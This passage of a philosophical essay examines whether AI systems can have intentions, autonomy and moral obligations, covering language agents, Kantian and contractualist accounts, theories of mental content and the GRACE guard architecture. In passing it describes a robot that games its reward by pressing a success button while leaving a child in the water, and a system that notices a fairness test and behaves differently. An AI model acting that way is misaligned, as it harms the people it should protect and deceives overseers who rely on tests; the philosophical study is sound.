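Powers applies this to a killing. Smith wants Jones dead, believes that a hard enough blow will kill him, and swings the weapon intending to hit him. If Smith had tripped and struck Jones by accident, no such reason would explain the death, though Smith might have been negligent. Suppose instead that a computer kills Jones. It represents that Jones is at certain coordinates, that Jones is to be killed, and that it should use lethal force against him. Powers says we would be tempted to call the computer a moral agent if these states caused the killing through the normal running of the software, but not if an electrical surge had switched the circuits.

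This separates actions from accidents, but it doesn't settle whose reason it was. Suppose an officer typed in Jones's name a minute earlier. The state "Jones is to be killed" still causes the killing through the normal running of the software, but it may be only a stored order. Powers therefore requires *internal* intentional states, which belong to the computer and emerge from its hardware and software. He gives no positive test for them, but asks what evidence could show that the computer's states are not meaningful to it, and can think of none. The same argument would support the claim that a parking meter has reasons. He is more convincing when he argues that failing to find reasons among the circuits proves little, because a brain scan wouldn't reveal a person's reasons either.

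Powers's definition of a moral agent also includes too much. A toddler who bites her brother to get his biscuit meets it, because she acts from her own reasons and harms someone. But he says that small children are not moral agents because they lack the rational capacity, though he supposes that they have intentional states. He therefore needs a further condition that the toddler fails to meet.

### Agents built from language models

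Powers was writing about future computers, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some existing systems have beliefs and desires on most theories of what these are. Their main examples are language agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent consists of a language model and a written record of the agent's observations, conclusions and plans. The model rates the importance of the agent's memories, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise in response to events.

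One agent's starting description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into its plans. To decide whether it wanted a party, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use definitions from Robert Stalnaker, which amount to this:

- An agent desires something if it is inclined to do what would help to produce that thing, supposing its beliefs were true.
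- An agent believes something if it is inclined to do what would help to get it what it wants, supposing that this and everything else it believes were true.

The agent seems to fit both definitions. It also has a desire on Dennett's view, because the goal of a party best explains its many conversations. The main exceptions are theories that require conscious experience. One holds that desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case, so an agent without feelings would have no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, however, find it conceivable that a desire to do one's duty could move someone without any pleasure. Eric Schwitzgebel treats dispositions to have certain experiences as part of believing, so on his view an agent without feelings could be a borderline believer.

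Since Stalnaker defines belief and desire in terms of each other, the same behaviour can fit several combinations of the two. The invitations alone don't show whether the agent wants a party, or wants only to do whatever its description requires and believes that the description requires a party. Suppose someone offers to replace the line about the party in its description with one about gardening. If the agent wants the party, it has a reason to refuse, because the party probably won't happen without its work, but if it wants only to follow its description, it has no such reason.

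Models' choices are another kind of evidence. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite a 2025 study in which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models' preferences already reflect coherent value systems. Preferences are coherent if they fit a single ranking. If the robot's controller would save a child before a dog and a dog before a float, it should also save a child before a float. In the ideal case, one could give each outcome a number such that the system chooses whichever of two outcomes has the higher number.

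Coherence of this kind would count against the idea that a model's choices come from many unrelated habits, but it wouldn't show that the model wants anything. A historian could consistently rank outcomes as Napoleon would have without sharing his preferences, and a model might likewise be predicting what people would choose. Its ranking would then be more like a belief about people than a desire. It would look more like a set of desires if the model also relied on it when acting, and gave up something it ranked lower to get something it ranked higher. It is also uncertain how far the coherence extends, since Cheung and colleagues found that most models' verdicts on moral dilemmas depend on how the question is worded.

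### Why a training reward is not the system's aim

It is tempting to think that a trained system must want whatever its makers rewarded. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, and an algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. A simple version of the rule is

θ′ = θ + α · R · ∂ log π(a | s)/∂θ

Here θ stands for the strengths of the network's connections, π(a | s) is the probability the network assigns to action a in situation s, R is the reward that followed, and α controls the size of the change. The change makes action a more likely in s if R is positive and less likely if R is negative. The reward is part of the rule that changes the network, but the network need not represent it. After training, engineers can switch the rule off, and the robot will still go into the water.

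People probably evolved to like sweet food because liking it helped their ancestors survive and have children, but someone who reaches for a peach wants the peach, not descendants. Training could similarly leave the robot aiming at a child's safety, at getting child-shaped things onto the bank, or at its trainers' approval, provided that each aim earned the same reward in practice.

It could also leave the robot aiming at the reward itself, but engineers would need separate evidence of that. They might test for it by putting a button beside the dock that records a successful rescue whenever the robot presses it. If the robot understands what the button does and wants only the reward, it should press the button and leave the child in the water.

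### Whether intentions need a first-person perspective

Even if a machine has states that work like desires, it may be unable to intend anything. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, examines an argument that Lynne Rudder Baker made in 1981. In the stronger form that Berkich thinks her conclusion needs, it runs as follows:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Forming intentions requires an irreducible first-person perspective.
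3. Machines necessarily lack such a perspective.

Therefore machines cannot be agents.

Baker took the second premise from Hector-Neri Castañeda's view that to intend something is to endorse a thought of the form "I shall do A". She called the first-person perspective irreducible because no name or description can replace "I". Oedipus, for example, can demand that someone find the killer of Laius without realising that he is the killer. The robot could store the sentence "Unit 7 will enter the water" without any thought that *it* will enter the water. For the third premise, Baker argued that a computer has only third-person information and rules for transforming it, and that no amount of such information forces anyone to move to a thought containing "I".

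Berkich rejects the second premise. On Davidson's account, someone acts with an intention if the relevant attitudes and beliefs cause the action in the right way, a condition that excludes lucky accidents. Suppose that Smith wants to go to London in England and boards a plane marked "London" that is bound for London, Ontario. A hijacker diverts it to England. Smith's reasons caused him to board, and he got where he wanted to go, but his reasons didn't get him there in the right way. This account doesn't require the agent to think "I shall". Berkich adds that a caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before fleeing a sabre-toothed tiger would lose time he needed to escape and would probably be killed.

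The agent still needs a belief about what its own action will achieve, which might seem to require a concept of "I" after all. Berkich replies that an agent can represent itself without being self-conscious. Baker later accepted that a dog digging up a bone has minimal agency because it reasons from its own point of view, even though it has no concept of itself. But she still held that moral agency requires the richer first-person perspective of persons.

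Berkich also challenges the third premise. He thinks it treats every machine like a wind-up toy car that follows a route cut into the edge of a plastic disc. A machine with sensors and the ability to learn is more like a car that detects obstacles and cuts new notches in its own disc. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity made maps and chose their own routes to places that mission control had selected. Berkich describes this as intention "of the crudest sort" and says further argument is needed to show that a computer could have beliefs and desires at all.

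These examples answer the worry that a machine only carries out its programmer's plan, but they don't answer Baker's point about "I". Sensors give a machine more information, but she held that no amount of third-person information would be enough. Her point matters most for thoughts about duty. The robot may register that the unit nearest the pond ought to go in, but stay in its dock because it doesn't register that it is the nearest unit. Engineers can handle the practical problem by making information about Unit 7 control Unit 7's motors. The robot would then use "Unit 7" much as people use "I" when they act. Whether that is enough for a moral agent depends on whether thinking "I" takes more than using it this way, and Berkich doesn't address that harder question.

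### Whether design removes autonomy

Gudmunsen accepts that many artificial agents have intentional states, but thinks these states usually have the wrong history. A moral agent must be responsible for what it does, and he holds that responsibility requires autonomy. He uses cases from the philosophical literature on manipulation to show that autonomy depends on history.

In one case, by Alfred Mele, Ann is a hard-working philosopher who loves her work. Beth has other interests, so her dean hires scientists who secretly give her Ann's values. Beth now works as hard as Ann and fully endorses her new life, but many people think she is no longer autonomous. In another case, a being called Diana, who can predict everything, assembles a fertilised egg so that the resulting man, Ernie, will grow up to do exactly what she wants. Unlike Beth, Ernie never had other values for Diana to override. Gudmunsen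 thinks Ernie still isn't autonomous, and that a designed machine is usually in the same position.

Gudmunsen's explanation builds on Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias's idea of a causal source, which is roughly the factor that most reliably makes a difference to what someone does. A pothole could be the causal source of a crash without excusing a distracted driver, so Gudmunsen counts only other agents. On his account, someone doesn't act autonomously if another agent's action is the causal source of what they do. For example, if the rescue robot's engineers had wanted it to collect litter, it would be collecting litter now. He thinks the same is true of all current artificial systems, including those that learn, because designers decide how they learn and what counts as success.

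The obvious reply is that other people and forces shape human beings too. Nobody chooses their genes or upbringing. Powers compares a program to a child's DNA and early lessons, which come from outside but don't stop the child from later acting for her own reasons. Harry Frankfurt says that what matters is what we are, not how we came to be that way. Gary Watson can't see why being determined by someone's purposes should threaten freedom more than being determined by nature. John Martin Fischer takes a middle position. He thinks scientists who change an adult's values undermine her responsibility, but someone they programmed from the start could still be responsible.

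Gudmunsen answers that evolution and chance aren't agents. Parents decide to have a child, but they don't select her genes, so their decision is not the source of what she later does. Upbringing determines some of a person's habits and tastes, but usually not enough to remove her overall autonomy. If a cult indoctrinated her from birth, he would say she probably wasn't responsible.

This answer is consistent, but Mele's variation on Beth's case shows that it has an odd consequence. In the variation, Beth gets Ann's values by passing through a strange electrical field, with no scientists involved. Gudmunsen accepts that this Beth is autonomous. Yet she has the same values as the manipulated Beth, the same ability to question them and the same lack of say in how she got them. The scientists' involvement is a good reason to blame them, but it is harder to see why it should also make the manipulated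 Beth less responsible for what she does afterwards.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest a better test. They consider the objection that training gives a system its values, so it can't be the author of its own idea of a good life. They reply that education also limits which ways of life people find appealing, yet people can revise what they learned, though often with great effort. They see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't do the same. The robot passes this test if it can examine the aims its engineers gave it and change them for reasons. A robot that could only carry out those aims would fail, as would a person who could never question what the cult taught her.

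Gudmunsen leaves open that a designed system could be autonomous, and proposes that designers simulate evolution and let the agents' aims emerge from it. Existing simulations, such as Avida, don't go far enough, because researchers set the tasks that the digital organisms evolve to solve. His simulation would need an environment that kept changing, perhaps with hot and cold regions and shifting land, so that evolution never settled. It would also need physics detailed enough for organisms to evolve new body parts, and perhaps brains, from something like cells.

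The designers would have to create a world and then never intervene in it. If they generated 10,000 worlds and ran the one most likely to produce brains, their choice might undermine the organisms' autonomy, so he suggests picking a world at random. He expects cooperation to evolve because it benefits organisms in so many environments. But the project would take enormous computing power, and the organisms' moral capacities would be suited to their own world, so someone would still have to adapt them to ours. An evolved agent might have aims entirely its own and no concern for a human child drowning in a pond.

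### From aims to moral obligations

An aim brings a kind of "ought" with it. If the robot wants to reach the child and can get past the fallen tree only on the left, it ought to go left. Kant called this a hypothetical imperative. It has the form "if you want X, do Y", and it stops applying if you no longer want X. In this sense a burglar ought to wear gloves, and a robot that wanted only to stay dry ought to remain in its dock. A moral obligation to save the child doesn't seem to depend in this way on what anyone wants.

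Followers of Hume think that reason can find the means to an end, but that only a desire can make something an end. They therefore think a moral agent needs the right concerns, such as sympathy that extends beyond the people close by. Philippa Foot argued in 1972 that morality gives reasons to those who care about things like other people's welfare. We can say that an indifferent man ought to help, just as we can say that a rude guest ought to follow etiquette, but she denied that this must give the indifferent man a reason to help. Engineers would have to build the least to satisfy this account. A robot that wanted children to be safe for their own sake would have a reason to go in. But engineers could also make a robot with no such reason by leaving the concern out, and many people will think that an obligation shouldn't be so easy to avoid.

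Kant thought that reason could require things of a person whatever she wanted. Before acting, she has to ask whether everyone could act on the same principle. He argued that nobody could consistently will that people never help one another, because anyone might need help. Real robots also depend on people, for power and repairs, though a robot that needed nothing might seem to be an exception. On this account, a moral agent needs the ability to step back from any of its desires and refuse to act on it, rather than an extra desire. A coherent ranking of outcomes doesn't show that a system has this ability, since the system could produce the ranking without ever asking whether it should act on it.

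Contractualists understand obligations as terms that people could justify to one another. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar develop a version of this view for machines, based on John Rawls's two moral powers. The first is the capacity for a conception of the good, which is the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what is worth doing. The second is the capacity for a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand, apply and act from fair terms of cooperation. Rawls thought that someone with only the first power would have ends but would not recognise that other people's claims count in their own right. A robot that has only aims is at best in that position.

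Acting *from* fair terms is different from merely complying with them. Suppose that robots and swimmers take turns using a landing stage. A robot that keeps to the rota while swimmers outnumber robots, but ignores it once robots are in the majority, was complying only because it had to. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think the difference is how robust the commitment is. They propose putting the same system through simulated votes, sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, to see whether it still acts fairly. Nobody can rerun a person's life like this, and Kant doubted that people can be certain even of their own motives. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that a system might notice the test and behave differently.

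Robustness seems necessary for acting from a principle, but it isn't sufficient. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar list several mechanisms that could make a machine's commitment robust, including software that monitors the system and blocks plans that break the rules. A would-be thief who never steals because a guard always stops him is robustly law-abiding, but he isn't honest. The machine's commitment would have to affect which plans it makes, not only which plans the software allows. Their other suggestion, examining a model's internal states to find out whether the principle is what leads it to its decision, addresses this better.

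They think that neither power requires feelings, partly because an artist who devotes her life to her work without caring whether it makes her happy still has a conception of the good. They avoid choosing between theories of mental states because Rawls wanted an idea of the person that people with different philosophies could share. That is a sensible way to decide who counts as a citizen, but it does not address premise 3 of the blocking argument. Understanding a principle of justice requires a thought with content, and a follower of Searle will say that the machine only appears to have one.

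Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that a language model on its own could ever have the two powers. A candidate would also need memory, stable dispositions and lasting commitments. They expect that engineers would have to design the powers in, but on Gudmunsen's account, doing so would usually prevent the machine from being responsible for how it used them.

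## Whether a machine can be built without a theory of intentionality

According to premise 5 of the blocking argument, we cannot build what we have no theory of. Someone who accepts this might conclude that a machine with moral obligations is impossible, that nobody could design one, or only that nobody could tell whether they had one.

### Content without a reduction

The lack of a theory can't make anything impossible, so the impossibility claim needs a further premise, such as that content isn't part of the natural world. Even that might not be enough, because if something non-physical gives people their thoughts, it somehow works together with their bodies, and perhaps it could work with a machine too. Alan Turing gave a similar answer in 1950 to the objection that God gives souls only to people. He said building a thinking machine would no more usurp God's power than having children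 does.

One can also hold that content is natural and still doubt that anyone needs a reduction of it, or could find one. Tyler Burge thinks no reduction is needed because a successful science already uses the notion of representation. In *A Real Science of Mind* (2010), Burge gives the example of a stone that looks the same size from six inches and from sixty yards, although its image on the retina changes enormously. He calls such abilities perceptual constancies. Vision scientists explain them by working out how the visual system gets from a changing stimulus to an accurate state. One method uses the angles of the two eyes. If the eyes are a distance b apart and point at angles α and β to the line between them, the distance d from that line to the object is

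d = b · sin α · sin β / sin(α + β)

If a person's eyes are 6 centimetres apart and each line of sight makes an 88-degree angle with the line between the eyes, the object they are looking at is about 86 centimetres away. A visual system that gets the angles wrong will represent the distance wrongly, so an explanation of how it judges distance already involves accuracy and error. Plants and bacteria also respond to light, but scientists can explain their responses by the properties of the light and where it strikes them.

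Burge denies that biological function could replace this notion of accuracy. A review of his 2010 book *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes an animal whose predator detector goes off too often. The false alarms might make the animal stronger and more agile, so an inaccurate detector could still benefit it. In *A Teleosemantic Response to Burge's Attack on Semantic Reductionism* (2024), Souza Filho replies that such a detector has two functions, to detect predators and to exercise the animal, and that a false alarm fulfils only the second. This handles the example, but Burge also argues more generally that evolution selects for useful responses, not accuracy as such. He accepts that a reduction is possible in principle but calls the attempt "probably pointless and hopeless".

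If Burge is right, premise 4 is true but is not much of an obstacle to building a machine that represents things. An engineer could give a robot perceptual constancies without reducing representation to anything else, and Burge regards constancies as sufficient for perception. If that applies to machines, a rescue robot that correctly judges a child's size at any distance may perceive her size. But Burge thinks even representing something as a piano or a teacup takes more than perception, so the robot would still be a long way from grasping an obligation.

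Frances Egan thinks there is no special relation between a mental state and what it is about, so there is nothing to reduce. Egan explains in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* that a scientific theory of vision describes a causal mechanism, the mathematical function it computes and the environment where it normally works. Saying that one of the mechanism's states represents an edge is a "gloss", an informal description that helps scientists sort the mechanism's results into accurate and mistaken ones. The same state could have had a different content or none. For the frog, a scientist may choose "fly" to explain the animal's place in its environment, "food" to explain how it survives, or "small dark moving thing" to explain how the mechanism works. On this view, Millikan and Neander could both be right, for different purposes.

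A commenter objected that calling something a prey-catching mechanism already interprets it. Egan replied that scientists do use content to describe the ability they want to explain, but needn't use it in the explanation. Her reply seems right about the explanation, but it leaves open what makes the original description true. *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (Orlandi, 2026) presents Egan's view as an alternative both to realism about mental representation and to treating it as a useful fiction. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) defends the opposing view that content contributes to explanations in parts of neuroscience. If Egan is right, premise 3 fails for much the same reason as it does on Dennett's view.

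Colin McGinn thinks that meaning is natural but that its explanation may be beyond us. Like Kripke's sceptic, McGinn (1993) finds the known facts about a speaker too limited to explain how a word such as "red" can apply to every red thing, including those in the distant future. He compares us to rats in a type of maze they can't map, who would be wrong to conclude that there was no maze. He argues that evolution gave us minds for representing what mattered to our survival, which didn't include how representation works.

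This argument would also predict that we couldn't understand atoms, which mattered just as little to our ancestors. McGinn doesn't claim to have proved his view, and slow progress on a hard problem could have more ordinary causes. Even if he is right, his view doesn't support the impossibility claim. He says in a note that the selves we know of are biological, but that we would need the missing theory to know whether non-biological ones are possible.

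### Making without understanding

On the second reading, nobody can set out to make a machine with moral obligations and know what to put in it. Premise 5 is false as a general claim about making things. Evolution produced thinkers without any theory. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines, and Carnot still believed that heat was a fluid. Engineers who train a neural network choose its general structure, its data and a way of scoring its outputs, but an algorithm sets the individual connections. Othello-GPT, for example, learned to keep track of the board without anyone programming a method for doing so.

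A defender of premise 5 can reply that people could recognise success in these cases without a theory. A mine owner could see whether the water was going down, and the Othello researchers could count illegal moves. Evolution had no goal, but an animal either left descendants or didn't. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a machine grasps an obligation. Trainers can reward a rescue robot for saving children and giving sensible reasons, but if Searle is right, the robot could get every reward without understanding anything.

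This reply shows that we can't reliably aim at what we can't recognise, but we might still make it without aiming at it. Othello-GPT developed a representation of the board because that helped it to predict moves. Grasping obligations might similarly help a machine behave well in situations its trainers never thought of. But the machine could also earn the same rewards in an easier way, such as by learning which requests people usually disapprove of. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that the two moral powers will emerge without deliberate design, but they think it may soon be possible to design them in.

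The Othello researchers also knew what a board was, so they knew what to look for inside the network. Researchers looking for a grasp of obligation have no such guide, so even if they built a machine that had this grasp, they might be unsure that they had succeeded.

### One refusal and nine verdicts

On the third reading of the argument, we could build a moral machine without recognising it as one. Joseph Priestley similarly made oxygen in 1774 and thought it was ordinary air with something removed.

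Suppose a language-model agent manages a company's rescue robots. Its developers trained it using feedback from raters who rewarded it for refusing harmful requests. A manager tells it to switch off the alarm at a public pond during the school holidays because false alarms are costing money. The agent refuses and writes that it ought to refuse because a child could drown. The theories differ on whether the agent grasps an obligation.

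| Theory | Does the agent grasp that it ought to refuse? | What the verdict depends on | Can anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | No, if all it does is run a program | Whether it has causal powers like the brain's | Not until we know which powers matter |
| Phenomenal intentionality | Only if it is or could be conscious | Whether it can have felt experience | There is no accepted test |
| Dretske and Fodor | Doubtful | Whether obligations can cause its "ought" state in the right way | Partly: experiments can show what triggers the state, but not whether obligations cause anything |
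| Millikan and Shea | Possibly, if their theories extend to moral thoughts | Why training kept the state behind the refusal | Partly, from training records and experiments |
| Brandom | Only if it can commit itself to what it says | Whether it answers challenges and others can hold it to its claims | Largely, by observing how it and others respond |
| Haugeland | Only if it cares about getting things right | Whether it refuses to tolerate its own errors | Yes, unless caring has to be felt |
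| Dennett | Yes, if that description predicts its behaviour best | How it behaves in many different situations | Yes |
| Egan | We can say so if this helps to explain what it does | How the mechanism works and what we want to explain | The mechanism, yes; there is no further fact about content |
| Gogoshin | It needn't, to be responsible | Whether it reliably follows its community's moral rules | Yes |

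More evidence would narrow some of these disagreements. The state that led the agent to refuse might have survived training because it tracked danger, or because raters liked refusals. Engineers could test this by giving the agent requests that raters had wrongly judged harmless, such as a routine valve change that would flood the shallow end where small children play. If the agent refused, raters' approval of similar answers would be a less likely explanation, though tracking danger isn't the same as grasping that one ought to prevent it.

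Engineers could also suppress the state that produces the refusal. If the agent then switched off the alarm but still wrote that it ought to keep the alarm on, the sentence would have a different source from the refusal, and we would have less reason to treat it as the agent's explanation for refusing.

Other disagreements would remain after every experiment. Suppose the agent gives the same verdict however the manager words the request, but changes it when someone shows that the pond is empty. Dennett would say that the agent thinks it ought to keep the alarm on. Searle could accept all the evidence and still deny that the agent understands anything. If a copy of the agent formed by chance, like Swampman, Dennett would credit it with the same thought, but Millikan would not. Brandom and Shea could disagree about an agent whose inner state tracks danger accurately but which always repeats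 the opinion of whoever spoke last.

In *Naturalising Representational Content*, Shea argues for pluralism, the view that there may be more than one correct account of what gives states their content. Shea proposes studying content through models in psychology and neuroscience that make successful predictions. This approach might show which theory best fits a rat's map of its surroundings. It is less helpful for the agent at the pond, because nobody has a comparably precise model even of how a person comes to think she ought to do something.

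Still, we are less ignorant about some machines than others. If the agent's refusal were a recording that played whenever someone typed "switch off", then according to nearly every theory in the table, the agent would not grasp an obligation. The third reading therefore applies only to sophisticated machines on which the theories conflict.

Mistakes about those machines could cause harm in either direction. If people wrongly think that the agent grasps its obligations, they may stop checking its decisions. The agent might switch off an alarm because a manager used unfamiliar wording, and a child could drown. The company might also try to blame the agent. Courts and regulators can prevent that without deciding what the agent understands, because an employer can be answerable for what its staff do even though the staff are moral agents.

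If people wrongly think the agent grasps nothing, they may treat its refusal as a fault, retrain it to obey, and lose a correct warning. They may also wrong the agent. Grasping an obligation doesn't by itself make something a person, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that if AI systems are persons, we would seriously wrong them by treating them as *merely* sentient. They want researchers to study AI systems' progress towards the two moral powers, alongside existing work on AI welfare, and want states and AI companies to be more deliberate about whether to create such systems.

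### Conforming to reasons while leaving agency open

Engineers can make machines behave better without first settling whether the machines are moral agents. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) call this an "as-if approach" in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*. They propose an architecture that makes an AI agent conform to moral reasons, but don't commit to the view that the result is a moral agent.

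Their complaint about most current systems is that a single procedure both pursues the system's goals and applies its moral constraints. This makes it hard to find out why the system did something, or to correct one part without affecting the rest. GRACE divides the work among three modules:

- The Moral Module uses explicit rules to decide which types of action are permissible.
- The Decision-Making Module, which contains the original agent, proposes a particular action.
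- The Guard checks the proposal and blocks it if it isn't of a permissible type.

If o is what the system observes and Φ is the set of permissible types of action, the steps are:

1. Φ = MoralModule(o)
2. proposal = DecisionModule(Φ, o)
3. action = Guard(proposal, Φ, o)

A Moral Advisor, such as a human overseer or a committee of experts, corrects the system when it acts impermissibly. The advisor says what the system should have done and why, and the Moral Module adds the reason to its rules. Rules can conflict, so the system also ranks some above others.

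Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an AI therapy assistant, though they stress that they don't endorse the hasty use of AI in therapy. The assistant starts with a rule to protect sensitive data and a higher-ranked rule to follow patients' wishes. A patient writes that she is going to the park and will hurt herself. Only the data rule applies, so the assistant protects her location and does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The Moral Module then adds a rule to report such risks and ranks it above the data rule.

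In a later case, the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. The new rule favours reporting the risk, and the rule about wishes favours staying silent. Nobody has ranked one rule above the other, so the Moral Module permits either action. The Decision-Making Module has to choose, and may consider how likely the patient is to hurt herself. If it decides to report the risk and proposes a phone call, the Guard can block the call if the number isn't an emergency number.

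This makes the grounds for a decision much easier to inspect and dispute. But when the rules don't settle a choice, it is made by the module that mainly pursues the system's goals. An adviser could add another ranking, but new conflicts will arise. The rules also can't help unless the system recognises that a message reveals a risk of harm, and a neural network that interprets messages may get this wrong. Two proof-of-concept versions exist, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. Jahn and colleagues still plan to measure how reliable the full architecture is, how much it reduces performance and how well it learns from real human advisers.

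If GRACE controlled the agent at the pond, the manager could find the rule behind its refusal and see who had added it. The rule's meaning might be entirely borrowed from the advisor, and blocking a bad plan is different from rejecting it because it is wrong. But the architecture leaves open the possibility that the agent inside it understands something. Jahn and colleagues allow the agent, at least in principle, to challenge the rules or how the system applies them, although the advisor has the final say. If the agent did grasp an obligation missing from the rules, it could object.
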